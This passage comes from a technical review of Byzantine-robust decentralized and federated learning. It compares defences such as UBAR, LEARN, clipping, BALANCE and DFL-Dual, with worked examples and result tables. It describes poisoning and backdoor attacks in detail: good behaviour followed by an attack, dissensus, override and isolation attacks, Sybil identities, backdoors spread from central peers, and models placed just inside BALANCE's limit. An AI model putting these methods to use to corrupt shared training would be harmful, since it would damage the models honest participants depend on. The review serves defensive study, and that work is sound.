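Gauntlet also selected the updates for the much larger model in *Covenant-72B*. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and the system used 16.9 of them, partly because of a limit of 20 per round. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The run shows that the scoring can work with strangers at a large scale, but it wasn't a controlled test against attackers, and nobody knows how many participants tried to do harm.

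Participants have to trust the validator. Several validators can score contributions, and each puts up tokens that it may lose for dishonest behaviour. A consensus procedure combines their scores to set the payments. But in the system that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest stake alone chooses whose updates count and supplies the copy of the model that newcomers start from. They suggest that later versions could share out these tasks. Updates are public, so others could repeat the loss tests if they knew which text the validator had used, but they would still need a way to overrule the validator.

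Giving every peer this job would be difficult in a network where models differ. An earlier version of Gauntlet let participants' models drift apart to some extent, and Lidin and colleagues found that they could not tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between models. Their system now relies on everyone holding the same model, but peers that average only with their neighbours hold different ones.

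### Good behaviour followed by an attack

Guo and colleagues raise a general objection to records of past behaviour in their paper on UBAR. An attacker can behave well at first and send harmful updates only in the last few rounds. By then it has a high weight, and training may end before the honest participants can repair the damage.

Forgetting reduces the value of a good record. The table applies the general rule to an attacker that has a weight of 1 when it turns hostile and receives evidence of zero in every round from then on. Its total influence is the sum of its weights over those rounds, expressed as the equivalent number of rounds at full weight.

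| β | Random variation, relative to one round | Weight after 5 hostile rounds | Weight after 10 hostile rounds | Total influence | Rounds for a newcomer to reach a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 100 | 230 |

A long memory gives steadier weights but lets an attacker do harm for longer, while a short one limits the harm but lets the attacker rebuild its weight quickly. With β at 0.3, an attacker could behave well for seven rounds, attack for two or three and start again. This would be less worthwhile if participants lost trust faster than they gained it, but honest ones would then need a way to recover from bad luck, such as SwarmShield's waiting period. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025), which concerns agreement among connected devices rather than training,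 describes a system that occasionally tries out low-rated devices for this reason.

Forgetting cannot stop the first harmful update, because a peer's weight falls only after there is evidence against it. Lidin and colleagues admit that a single very long update could disrupt the model before Gauntlet reacts. They therefore limit each participant's influence by rescaling all updates to the same length. After averaging, they keep only the sign of each entry, so no parameter can move by more than the learning rate in a round. *Covenant-72B* describes a similar limit based on the median update length.

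These limits still leave an attacker some room. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and 14 honest participants and one attacker send updates of length 1. If an honest update is spread evenly, each entry is 0.001, so the honest entries for a parameter add up to at most 0.014. The attacker can put its whole length into 5,000 parameters, with 0.0141 in each, and decide the direction in which all of them move. (Gauntlet also compresses the updates, which this calculation leaves out.)

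Delays in testing give the attacker more time. If 25 participants are active and the validator tests five at random, each takes the loss test in a fifth of the rounds on average. An attacker has a 33 per cent chance of avoiding the test for five rounds in a row, and a single bad result only lowers its running rating. The checks that need little compute cover all the top participants in every round, but they do not measure harm. Gauntlet also pays the attacker for its good updates while it waits, which offsets some of the cost of waiting.

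The most direct response is to test every update before using it, as BANT does. However, the protection then comes from the new test rather than from the record of past behaviour, and the test requires reliable trial data and a loss calculation for every participant in every round.

There is little experimental evidence on any of these replies. Bouhaddi and Adi included attackers that appeared and disappeared during training, and their full method detected more than 90 per cent of them. That method used both the reputations and the alarm, so the result does not show whether forgetting alone would have been enough. The attackers also did not have to earn a reputation first, because every neighbour starts with the maximum reputation of 1.

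## How many honest neighbours are needed, and where

All the methods so far depend on having enough honest participants, but their designers mean at least four different things by this:

- An overall limit: at most a given number or fraction of all participants are malicious.
- A local limit: no honest peer has more than a given share of malicious neighbours.
- A connected honest subgraph: any two honest peers can reach each other through a chain of honest peers.
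- One identity per participant: nobody can join several times under different names.

A network can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. The table shows what four of the serverless methods need.

| Method | Overall limit | Local limit | Connected honest subgraph | One identity each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | no | yes, and each peer must know it | yes | implicitly |
| LEARN | yes, a known f | follows from the overall limit | automatic | yes, through authentication |
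| Self-centred clipping | no | yes, depending on connectivity | yes | set aside as a separate problem |
| BALANCE | no | no | assumed, but unused in the proofs | implied by a fixed network |

LEARN needs no separate local limit because every peer is linked to every other, so all peers face the same attackers. Fang and colleagues list both LEARN and UBAR as needing a complete network, but they say this only of LEARN in their text. Guo and colleagues tested UBAR with about 40 per cent of the possible links, so its listing is probably a mistake.

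BALANCE assumes that the honest peers form a connected subgraph, which Fang and colleagues call critical because it rules out an honest peer with only malicious neighbours. Yet neither of their proofs uses this assumption, and the bounds hold even for a peer that learns from nobody. One of their experiments probably broke the assumption too, because four attackers on a ring of 20 peers split the honest peers into disconnected groups unless all four attackers sit side by side. Even so, BALANCE's worst error on such a ring was 0.12.

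### From 20 per cent overall to 75 per cent locally

Suppose 4 of 20 peers are malicious and each peer has four neighbours. If an honest peer is linked to three of the attackers, 75 per cent of its neighbours are malicious, although only 20 per cent of all peers are. If that peer used the median or the trimmed mean, the attackers would outvote its one honest neighbour.

If the peer's neighbours are a random draw from the other 19, the chance of getting exactly three attackers is

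C(4,3) × C(15,1) / C(19,4) = 4 × 15 / 3,876 ≈ 1.5%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That is unlikely for any one peer, but there are 16 honest peers, so about one turns up for every four networks of this kind. Less extreme cases are common. The chance of having at least two malicious neighbours is 18 per cent, so on average nearly three of the 16 honest peers are in that position.

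Sharma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Learn Collaboratively* that peers can assume a higher fraction of attackers than the network contains and still leave some neighbourhoods unprotected. In the example, peers that assumed 40 per cent, twice the true share, would still have underestimated the share of attackers around the unlucky peer.

Having more neighbours helps. With ten neighbours each, no peer can have more than 40 per cent attackers among its neighbours, because there are only four attackers. The 2024 simulations by Fang and colleagues used this set-up by default, so most of every honest peer's neighbours in those tests were honest.

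Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso observe in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) that many algorithms let participants pick their own neighbours, so an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance for its position. Four attackers with four links each could give each of five honest peers three attacking neighbours.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of position with three random networks, each with 4 attackers among 20 peers. Links between attackers and honest peers made up 16, 22 and 32 per cent of all links. Under the Trim attack, the trimmed mean's worst error rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and then 0.87, and the median's from 0.41 to 0.62 and 0.88. BALANCE stayed at 0.10 or 0.11. The networks also differed in other ways, so the share of links may not explain the whole rise. Even the 32 per cent share is no more than chance would produce, since 64 of the 190 possible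 pairs, or 34 per cent, join an attacker to an honest peer. The attackers did not seek out extra links in any of the three networks.

### Weak links between honest groups

Honest peers also need paths to each other that avoid attackers. If removing the attackers splits the network, every message between the separate parts passes through an attacker, so no method can reliably train on everyone's data. The usual minimum assumption is therefore that the honest peers form a connected subgraph. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) makes the same assumption for peers that combine ranked preferences instead of models.

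A single link between two groups of honest peers may not be enough for them to find the average of their values. He et al. proved this with two groups, A and B, in which each peer has a link to every other peer in its group. One link joins the groups, and one attacker has a link to each group. Everyone in A holds the value 0.

Suppose everyone in B also holds 0, so the honest average is 0, and the attacker imitates another group whose members all hold 1. Now suppose everyone in B holds 1, so the honest average is 0.5, and the attacker imitates a group that holds 0. In both cases, A sees one group with 0 and another with 1 and cannot tell which is real, so its answer will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. With ten peers in each group, the attacker needs only 2 of the network's 93 links.

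The attacker succeeds here by inventing a group of peers. If every peer had a list of the members and each member signed its value, A could ask for the signatures, and the invented group would have none. He et al. consider this impractical for general networks because every peer would need an identifier that all the others know.

Weak links between groups can keep them from reaching a shared model, even with no attacker and IID data. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues trained two groups joined by one link, using the trimmed mean and a rule based on the geometric median. The average model within each group was over 80 per cent accurate, but the average over both groups was below 30 per cent. The groups had reached different models that worked well separately but poorly when averaged, like the digit networks that McMahan and colleagues trained from different starting points and then averaged.

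He and colleagues also designed an attack called dissensus for networks of this kind. Averaging normally pulls an honest peer towards its honest neighbours. A dissensus attacker sends each honest neighbour a different model, chosen to pull it the other way, so that the honest peers drift apart. When He and colleagues placed attackers at both ends of the link between the groups, the models trained with clipping got worse as the attackers' weight grew. At high weights, the model averaged over everyone did worse than the model averaged within either group, so the groups had in effect separated.

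The attack also works in better-connected networks. In the default network of Fang and colleagues, it raised the worst error to 0.87 with the median, 0.86 with the trimmed mean and 0.69 with LEARN. UBAR's error rose from 0.14 to 0.23, and BALANCE's stayed at 0.10. The error with clipping reached 0.91, although Fang and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of clipping.

The simplest remedy is to add links. In the theory for clipping, the attacker weight a network can tolerate grows with the square of s, the connectivity of the honest subgraph. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one extra random link between two groups raised s from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which would more than triple the tolerable weight. Clipping then converged faster, but the trimmed mean, the geometric median and UBAR gained nothing from the link alone when the groups held different digits.

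### How many attackers a network can bear

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) derives a more precise limit. When all links have equal weight, the limit depends on b, the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest peer has, and μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. Algebraic connectivity measures how hard the subgraph is to split in two. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with each peer's number of links within the subgraph on the diagonal and −1 for every link. It is 0 if the subgraph is already split, and equals the number of peers in the subgraph if they are all linked to each other.

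The goal is modest. After an exchange, the honest peers' models should on average be closer to the original honest average than before. Gaucher and colleagues proved that if

μ₂ ≤ 2b

then no method can guarantee this for every network with those two values. In a complete network, μ₂ is the number of honest peers and b is the number of attackers, so fewer than a third of the peers may be malicious. This is the same limit as in LEARN's n ≤ 3f result.

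The condition does not depend on how many honest neighbours a peer has. If two groups of ten honest peers are fully linked within each group and joined by one link, every peer has at least nine honest neighbours, but μ₂ is only 0.17, so a single malicious neighbour is too many. If every peer instead has k links to the other group, with k at most 5, then μ₂ is 2k and the condition for a possible guarantee becomes k > b. Each peer therefore needs more honest links to the other group than it has malicious neighbours, and links within its own group don't count towards that number.

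A peer with few honest neighbours also limits the whole network, because μ₂ can barely exceed the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest peer has. In the example with 20 peers, the peer with three malicious neighbours has only one honest neighbour, so μ₂ is at most 1.07, while 2b is 6. Even two malicious neighbours out of four would be too many. A random network of this kind will usually contain an honest peer with at least two malicious neighbours, so limiting malicious peers to 20 per cent of the network offers little protection when each peer has four neighbours.

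These limits apply to guarantees based on μ₂ and b alone. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a particular network may tolerate more attackers than those guarantees cover.

The paper also proposes a clipping rule, CS₊, whose guarantee holds when 4b < μ₂. Each peer ranks its neighbours by their distance from its own model and sets the clipping radius to the 2b-th largest distance. If five neighbours lie at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 60 and b is 1, the radius is 2, so the model at distance 60 has no more influence than the honest ones at distance 2. In a complete network, the rule tolerates up to a fifth of the peers being malicious. An earlier rule, IOS, is guaranteed to tolerate only about 1 per cent when there are 100 honest peers. Another version of clipping reaches the limit of 2b, but it requires knowing which neighbours are honest.

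The peers still have to know b, or at least an upper limit on it. A fixed radius would remove that need, but it cannot meet the definition of robustness that Gaucher and colleagues use, because it lets an attacker pull honest models apart by the same amount whether they are almost identical or far apart.

Repeating the exchange brings the honest peers into agreement, but each repetition lets the attackers add a little bias. The honest peers may then agree closely on a result that is further from the honest average than their starting values.

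Gaucher and colleagues criticise the dissensus attack for being planned only one exchange ahead. Their own attack finds the two parts of the honest network with the weakest connection between them and keeps pushing them apart. They tested it on MNIST in a network with μ₂ = 16, where CS₊ has a guarantee with up to three malicious neighbours per peer and no method can have one with eight or more. The new attack harmed the clipping rule of He and colleagues and two others more than dissensus did, but CS₊ held up well.

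### One attacker among nine

Raynal and colleagues tried two new attacks on self-centred clipping, each with a single malicious peer among nine. In the override attack, the attacker cancels the influence of a peer's honest neighbours and moves that peer's model towards one the attacker has chosen. In the isolation attack, the attacker cancels the other peers' influence on a single victim, which then learns nothing from them.

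Both exploit the trust that a peer places in its own model. Clipping limits how far the model can move in one round, but the peer measures the next round's limit from the model's new position. With a clipping radius of 1 and a weight of one fifth, an attacker can move a peer's model by 0.2 per round, and 45 such steps would cover a distance of 9. The attacker's honest neighbours then pass the change on to their own neighbours.

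The peers trained for 300 rounds to recognise MNIST digits from non-IID data. The torus is a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap round, so every peer has four neighbours. The dumbbell is two groups of four honest peers joined by one link. The theoretical radius is the one that requires knowing who is honest. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Radius | No attack | Override | Isolation, victim | Isolation, others |
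|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | theoretical | 83.9 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 62.1 |
| Torus | fixed at 1 | 87.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 49.4 |
| Dumbbell | theoretical | 62.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.3 |
| Dumbbell | fixed at 1 | 80.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 35.3 |

All the peers reached the attacker's chosen model within 150 rounds. That model had every parameter at zero, so their accuracy of 9.8 per cent was no better than guessing. The attacker overrode their models faster with the theoretical radius than with the fixed one, because the attack made that radius grow. In the dumbbell, the victim was also the link between the two groups, so isolating it cut the others off from half of the data.

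Raynal et al. state that their set-up meets all the assumptions of the clipping rule. It keeps the honest peers connected, but the convergence theorem also requires the attackers' weight to be small compared with the square of the connectivity. Later theory by Gaucher et al. suggests how demanding this condition is. With the attacker removed, μ₂ is 2 for the torus and about 0.35 for the dumbbell, and b is 1 in both, which puts the torus exactly at the point where guarantees stop and the dumbbell far beyond it. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how easily an ordinary test network can fail to meet its conditions. He et al. had earlier reported excellent results for clipping on a torus with nine honest and two malicious peers, under less tailored attacks.

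The attacker in these tests also knew every message in the network, which Raynal and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. In the torus, a real attacker would see the models of only one of the three honest peers that influence each of its neighbours. It could see the other two by linking to more peers, if the network allowed that.

Their broader claim is that peer-to-peer training is always less robust than training with a server. They give four reasons:

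- A participant has an influence of 1/n on a server's model, where n is the number of participants, but a larger influence on a peer with few neighbours.
- It can single out one victim, whereas a server sends everyone the same model.
- It can send different models to different neighbours.
- It sees the models of individual neighbours, whereas a client sees only the combined result.

Each neighbour has less influence on a peer that has more links. When Raynal and colleagues ran the dissensus attack on nine peers with plain averaging, the honest peers' models ended up furthest apart on a ring and closest together in a complete network. But even in a complete network, an attacker that sent each peer's model back with a little noise added did more harm than one that sent noise to a server. The number of messages in a complete network also grows with the square of the number of peers.

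Raynal and colleagues assume an honest server in their comparison. A corrupted server can give every client a bad model at once, while a single peer can do this only if it is similarly central. Whether peers are worse off overall depends on how likely the server is to fail or cheat, which the comparison leaves out.

Other work qualifies the claim but does not answer it directly. Li and colleagues argue that the training protocol matters as well as the shape of the network, and that peers solving one joint optimisation problem differ in robustness from peers that train separately and then average. BALANCE and CS₊ both withstood attacks that defeated clipping, but their own tests did not include the override attack. An attacker might get round BALANCE by sending models just inside the acceptance limit and gradually moving its target.

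### Central attackers

The attacker's position matters for backdoors too. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) considers an adversary who chooses which existing peers to take over by their centrality in the network. Measures of centrality include the number of links a peer has and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Each captured peer uses a scaling attack to plant the backdoor. More poisoned examples and a larger scaling factor make the backdoor work more often but reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which could give the attack away.

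A central position should ease this trade-off, because a peer with many links can spread the backdoor directly to more neighbours. A rule that only counts malicious peers would treat two captured peers at the edge of the network the same as two at its centre.

This is also a concern for networks that add central peers on purpose. Sharma and colleagues propose a few hubs that combine models, with each ordinary participant linked to at least two of them. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 64 participants and five hubs, this gave better accuracy than a peer-to-peer network with slightly more links. On average, each hub received models from about 26 participants, while each peer in the other network had fewer than five neighbours, so attackers are less likely to form a majority around a hub. But the hubs become the best targets. Sharma and colleagues suggest that hubs warn each other about suspected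 attackers and treat any hub that ignores the warnings as malicious, although their comparison included no attacks.

### Fake identities

Every limit so far counts participants or their links. If one attacker can join under several names (a Sybil attack), the counts no longer mean much. Suppose a network using LEARN has nine honest peers and one malicious one. The limit n ≥ 3f + 1 holds, since n is 10 and 3f + 1 is 4. If the attacker joins under five names, which takes no new data and hardly any new hardware, n becomes 14 and f becomes 5, and LEARN would need at least 16 peers.

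Assuming a larger f doesn't help for long, because the attacker can keep adding identities until their number exceeds any limit. The same applies to ρ in UBAR and b in CS₊.

Rules that do not count attackers are still vulnerable to one attacker posing as many neighbours. With clipping, five honest neighbours and equal weights for all models, including the node's own, a single malicious neighbour has one seventh of the weight. If it poses as ten neighbours, it has ten sixteenths. BALANCE averages all the models it accepts from neighbours, so with five honest neighbours, ten fake ones that stay within its limit would make up two thirds of that average. Both rules still limit how far each model can shift the result, but the shifts from the fake neighbours add up.

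El-Mhamdi and colleagues rule out Sybil attacks in LEARN by assuming that honest peers can authenticate the source of every message, which they say also prevents forged messages. Authentication alone prevents only the forgeries. A digital signature proves which key signed a message, but one person can hold many keys. To prevent Sybil attacks, someone also has to decide who may have a key. This matters for LEARN because El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention social network accounts as possible participants, and fake accounts are easy to create there.

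The other methods do not address this problem either. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the network, so it cannot add peers or links. He and colleagues call Sybil attacks an important but separate issue. They note that solutions without a central authority are difficult and sometimes rely on blockchains or on proof that each account belongs to a different person.

A group of hospitals can avoid the problem by admitting only members it has checked. Open training runs can instead require work for each identity. In Gauntlet, for example, every participant is supposed to train on its own assigned text, so an attacker with ten names would need to do roughly ten participants' work to keep them all in good standing. The defence then depends on a limit on attackers' computing power instead of their number, and a well-funded attacker could still afford a majority.

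## The defences tested against the same attacks

Most of the experiments so far compare one method with a few others, and each study uses its own data, network and attacks. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested UBAR, LEARN, clipping, the peer version of FLTrust and their own method, BALANCE, under the same conditions.

By default, 4 of the 20 peers were malicious, each peer had ten neighbours, and about 80 per cent of each peer's examples came from one class. On MNIST, the peers trained for 2,000 rounds, and each gave its own model half of the weight. Fang and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times and reported the highest error among the honest peers, because an average can hide a few ruined models.

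### Results on handwritten digits

The table gives the worst error on MNIST. The last column gives the share of images with a trigger on which the backdoor worked.

| Method | No attack | Feature attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| FLTrust, peer version | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| UBAR | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
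| LEARN | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Clipping | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Peers that trained alone had errors of at most 0.29. Every method except BALANCE had a higher error than that under at least one attack, so at least one honest peer would have done better training alone. UBAR's error stayed steady under every attack except the Feature attack, which raised it to 0.90 even when only 2 of the 20 peers were malicious.

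With FLTrust, the backdoor worked on 73 per cent of the marked images while the error on ordinary digits stayed at 0.10, so a peer that checked only its accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

BALANCE also did well on the other image and sensor datasets, where no attack raised its error by more than 0.03. The other methods' weaknesses varied by dataset. On MNIST, FLTrust failed under the Feature attack but had an error of only 0.13 under the Gaussian attack. On Fashion-MNIST, its error was 0.19 under the Feature attack and 0.90 under the Gaussian attack. On the HAR smartphone data, neither UBAR nor LEARN had an error above 0.13 under any attack. On CelebA, where the model decides whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, LEARN had an error of 0.31 with no attackers, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary trimmed mean.

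### Looking for the causes

Another experiment by Fang and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt their view that skewed data explain FLTrust's failures. They had peers fit a linear formula to artificial IID data, so that every peer's data represented the whole task. The Trim attack still raised FLTrust's mean squared error from 0.41 to 8.00, while BALANCE stayed at 0.36. (An error of 0.36 is lower than the noise they report adding should allow, unless the test values had no noise, but this affects all the methods alike.)

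Skewed data cannot explain a failure on IID data. The changes made to FLTrust for use without a server are more likely causes, especially comparing whole models instead of updates. The cosine test may also explain why FLTrust's results under random attacks are erratic. A long vector of random numbers is almost at right angles to a peer's model, and its cosine is as likely to be slightly positive as slightly negative, so a test based only on the sign would accept it about half the time. Fang and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

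UBAR's failure under the Feature attack is stranger. Training on this attack's random inputs, which have a variance of 1,000, should produce models that are both distant and inaccurate, and UBAR tests for both. Yet on the artificial IID data, UBAR's error went above 100 under this attack and stayed at 0.40 under all the others. Because the data was IID and the peers knew exactly what share of their neighbours was malicious, neither skewed data nor a bad estimate of that share can explain the result.

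One possible cause is numerical overflow. The artificial task has 100 inputs, so a poisoned example has a squared length of about 100,000. With the learning rate of 0.0006, a training step on that example alone would overshoot and multiply the prediction error by about 59. If this happens repeatedly, the parameters grow until the computer can only store them as "not a number". Sorting distances that include such values can give unpredictable results, depending on the software. A peer using BALANCE would reject the model, because the comparison "distance ≤ limit" is false when the distance is not a number.

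The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. Krum, which also ranks models by distance, failed under the Feature attack wherever UBAR did. Both withstood it on HAR, which uses logistic regression, a model whose gradients do not grow with its parameters. In a variant where peers treated their own model as one more candidate instead of giving it a fixed weight of one half, UBAR's error under the Feature attack was 0.26, against 0.25 with no attack. A malicious peer may carry over less of its own damaged model in that variant, which would slow any runaway growth. This is only a correlation, and testing the explanation would require inspecting the code or repeating the runs with a check for overflow. Until then, the 0.90 error is weak evidence against UBAR's two filters.

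Missing links explain little of LEARN's failure. The default network has only about half of the links that LEARN's theory requires, but adding all the missing ones reduced the error under the Trim attack only from 0.57 to 0.49. The error was lower, at 0.27 and 0.33, on two networks with fewer links than the complete one.

Under the Trim attack, LEARN's honest peers agreed closely on a bad model. Fang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between each honest peer's final model and the honest average, and found it was only 0.01. They ran a simplified LEARN with fewer exchanges than the proof requires, but a faithful version might not have done much better. With 4 attackers among 20 peers, the constant C in LEARN's guarantee is 4 × 4/√16 = 4, compared with 0.94 for training alone, so LEARN can have a higher error than training alone without contradicting the theorem.

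### Fewer digits per peer and unreliable connections

When each peer held only three of the ten digits, UBAR's error rose from 0.14 to 0.42 with no attackers present. The evidence for a cause is better here because Fang and colleagues changed only the data. Both of UBAR's filters are biased against neighbours with different data, and the experiment does not show how much each filter contributed to the rise in error.

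Leaving the network would not have helped these peers. A peer that has seen only three digits can recognise at most about 30 per cent of a balanced test set, so training alone would have given them an error of about 0.70.

The result of 0.42 is a failure only because the test covered all ten digits. In *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT* (2025), peers also test each other's models on local data, but the goal is a personalised model for each peer. With that goal, a peer may lose little by rejecting a neighbour whose data differ from its own.

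When each peer held examples of three digits, BALANCE had an error of 0.10 without an attack and at most 0.14 with one. LEARN also had an error of 0.10 without an attack, but under the Trim attack its error was 0.61 and FLTrust's was 0.90.

Fang and colleagues then gave every peer a 20 per cent chance of losing its connection in each round. The table shows the effect on the worst error under the Gaussian attack.

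| Method | All peers connected | 20 per cent chance of dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, peer version | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| UBAR | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| LEARN | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Clipping | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.12 |

LEARN's error was about 0.90 under five of the seven attacks, probably because it trims too few values when honest neighbours drop out. For example, if three of a peer's ten neighbours are malicious, the peer trims 30 per cent of the values from each end, rounded up. If four of the seven honest neighbours then drop out, three honest and three malicious ones remain. The peer removes two values from each end and averages the other two. If the attackers all push in the same direction, one of those two values comes from an attacker.

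If the attackers stay connected, at least four of the seven honest neighbours are missing in about 3 per cent of rounds, or about 67 of the 2,000. One such round can be enough when the malicious values are very large.

The table seems to support this explanation only in part. It fits UBAR, which also relies on a known share of malicious neighbours, and BALANCE and clipping, which do not. But FLTrust failed too, and it doesn't use that share. It possibly failed because fewer honest models are left to dilute the malicious ones it accepts.

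Without a server, peers may also choose different defences. When each peer chose one of six older rules at random, the worst error among the peers was 0.14 without an attack and at least 0.90 under the Feature, Krum and adaptive attacks. The worst error may belong to a peer that chose a weak rule, so these results do not prove that a badly defended peer endangers a well-defended neighbour. When each peer instead drew a fixed weight at random for its own model, BALANCE's error rose to 0.16 even without attackers, the same as for plain averaging.

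### What limits the comparison

Fang and colleagues designed the winning method, chose its settings and wrote or adapted the code for its rivals, which weakens their comparison. Elkordy and colleagues' comparison of Basil with UBAR has the same weakness. Small choices can greatly affect the results, as changing how UBAR treats a peer's own model did.

UBAR, Krum and the trimmed mean had an advantage because they were given the true share of malicious peers in every neighbourhood, which real peers would have to estimate. FLTrust, however, was tested without its root dataset, graded trust scores or comparison of updates. The original version had an error of at most 0.06 in the main 2020 tests on non-IID MNIST, with the same share of malicious participants. The 0.88 therefore shows that this adaptation performs poorly, but it is weak evidence of how FLTrust would perform in a network where peers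 share a good root dataset.

The adaptive attack makes small changes to honest models, chosen with knowledge of BALANCE's rule, and Fang and colleagues used this same attack on every method. UBAR's 0.14 in that column therefore does not show how UBAR would fare against an attacker that tries to get onto its shortlist with a model that has a low loss on the victim's data. The column is also an awkward basis for ranking the methods, because the attack was designed against only BALANCE.

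It may not be the worst attack on BALANCE either. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE withstood it even when 80 per cent of the peers were malicious. With 16 malicious peers out of 20, an honest peer has at most three honest neighbours, and at least 70 per cent of its neighbours are malicious. Since the attack did so little harm under those conditions, either BALANCE is a very good defence or the attack is not very strong.

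The scale was also small. The largest network had 50 peers, and the digit classifier has well under a million parameters.

### Tests with a malicious majority

Sun and colleagues published their own comparison in the same year, in which DFL-Dual performed best. They used ten peers, six of them malicious by default, and similarly skewed data. They reported average accuracy instead of the worst peer's error. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a small image network trained on MNIST. IOS repeatedly discards the model furthest from the average of those that remain.

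| Method | Accuracy, label flipping | Accuracy, Krum attack | Accuracy, scaling attack | Backdoor success, scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 26.05 | 71.14 | 49.61 | 100 |
| FLTrust, peer version | 18.28 | 20.01 | 9.8 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.45 | 30.35 | 96.92 | 99.99 |
| IOS | 0.24 | 77.08 | 11.01 | 97.43 |
| DFL-Dual | 96.64 | 96.14 | 96.21 | 0.50 |

With no attack, plain averaging reached 95.39 per cent. A model that answered "0" for every image would score 9.8 per cent, the same as FLTrust. Multi-Krum under the scaling attack is a clearer example of the problem seen with FLTrust above, because its model was almost perfectly accurate even though the backdoor almost always worked.

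IOS's accuracy of 0.24 per cent under label flipping is far below the 10 per cent that guessing would give, so the model had evidently learned the attackers' labels. When six of ten peers send similar models, the honest peers' models are the outliers, and a rule that discards outliers removes them.

The two studies disagree about FLTrust. Under the Krum attack, Fang and colleagues measured an error of 0.91 for plain averaging and 0.10 for FLTrust, while Sun and colleagues found plain averaging far more accurate than FLTrust. Attackers made up 20 per cent of peers in one study and 60 per cent in the other. The measures also differed, and an average of 71 per cent could include some peers with ruined models. The studies may also have tested different versions of FLTrust. Sun and colleagues describe one that gives distant neighbours a low trust score, whereas Fang and colleagues' version gives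 equal weight to every neighbour it accepts. Nobody has varied these conditions separately.

Sun and colleagues report 98.44 per cent accuracy for Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST under the scaling attack. This is probably a misprint, because plain averaging reached only 84.85 per cent without any attack. Their largest model, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, was right only about half of the time even without an attack. With DFL-Dual, its accuracy stayed between 48.8 and 50.0 per cent under the standard attacks.

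Their comparison leaves out UBAR, LEARN and BALANCE. BALANCE and DFL-Dual each did well in their designers' tests with up to 80 per cent malicious peers, but neither study compared the two.

### A retest that favours UBAR

Rangwala and colleagues compared BALANCE with UBAR in the first version of their SketchGuard paper, in October 2025. They used CelebA and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each peer holds the work of one writer. Twenty peers trained over five networks, from a ring to a complete network, and up to 80 per cent of the peers were malicious.

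UBAR's average error was 0.2 percentage points lower than SketchGuard's, and SketchGuard's error was almost identical to BALANCE's. On the well-connected networks, all three kept the error below 20 per cent even when 80 per cent of the peers were malicious. On the ring, their accuracy fell substantially once more than 40 per cent were malicious.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the retest used only the Gaussian attack and an optimised attack from the same work as the Krum and Trim attacks. UBAR had withstood all of these in the default 2024 set-up. The retest did not include the Feature attack. The peers' data also differed mainly in handwriting, which should disturb UBAR's loss test less than missing digits do, and the measure was again an average. UBAR's better results took more computing time. With 299 neighbours, a peer took 2.14 seconds per round to screen and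 combine models with UBAR and 0.99 seconds with BALANCE.

### An attack from inside BALANCE's limit

A later version of the same paper contains the most damaging result for BALANCE. Rangwala and colleagues trained 50 peers, 30 per cent of them malicious, to recognise 47 kinds of handwritten letters and digits. The attackers set the distance between their models and the victim's model to a chosen fraction of BALANCE's limit.

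BALANCE rejected malicious models at 1.05 times the limit, and the average error was 0.29. It accepted them at 0.95 times the limit, and the error was 0.90, rising to 0.91 at 0.80 times the limit. Guessing would give an error of about 0.98, so the honest models had lost nearly everything they had learned. SketchGuard, which applies the same limit, offered little protection.

The limit in this test was much looser than in the 2024 study. Rangwala and colleagues set γ to 2, which they call BALANCE's published default, but Fang and colleagues used 0.3. If a peer's model has a length of 10, a γ of 2 allows a distance of 20 at the start of training, while a γ of 0.3 allows only 3. With the looser limit, the peer would accept an exact reversal of its own model.

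Tightening the limit reduced the damage. With attackers at 0.95 times the limit, the error was 0.90 for a γ of 2, 0.57 for a γ of 1 and 0.34 for a γ of 0.5. Rangwala and colleagues conclude that the weakness "belongs to the filter, not to γ = 2". They are right that any limit leaves attackers some room within it, but most of the damage in their test came from the loose setting. They did not test a γ of 0.3, where the trend suggests a smaller effect.

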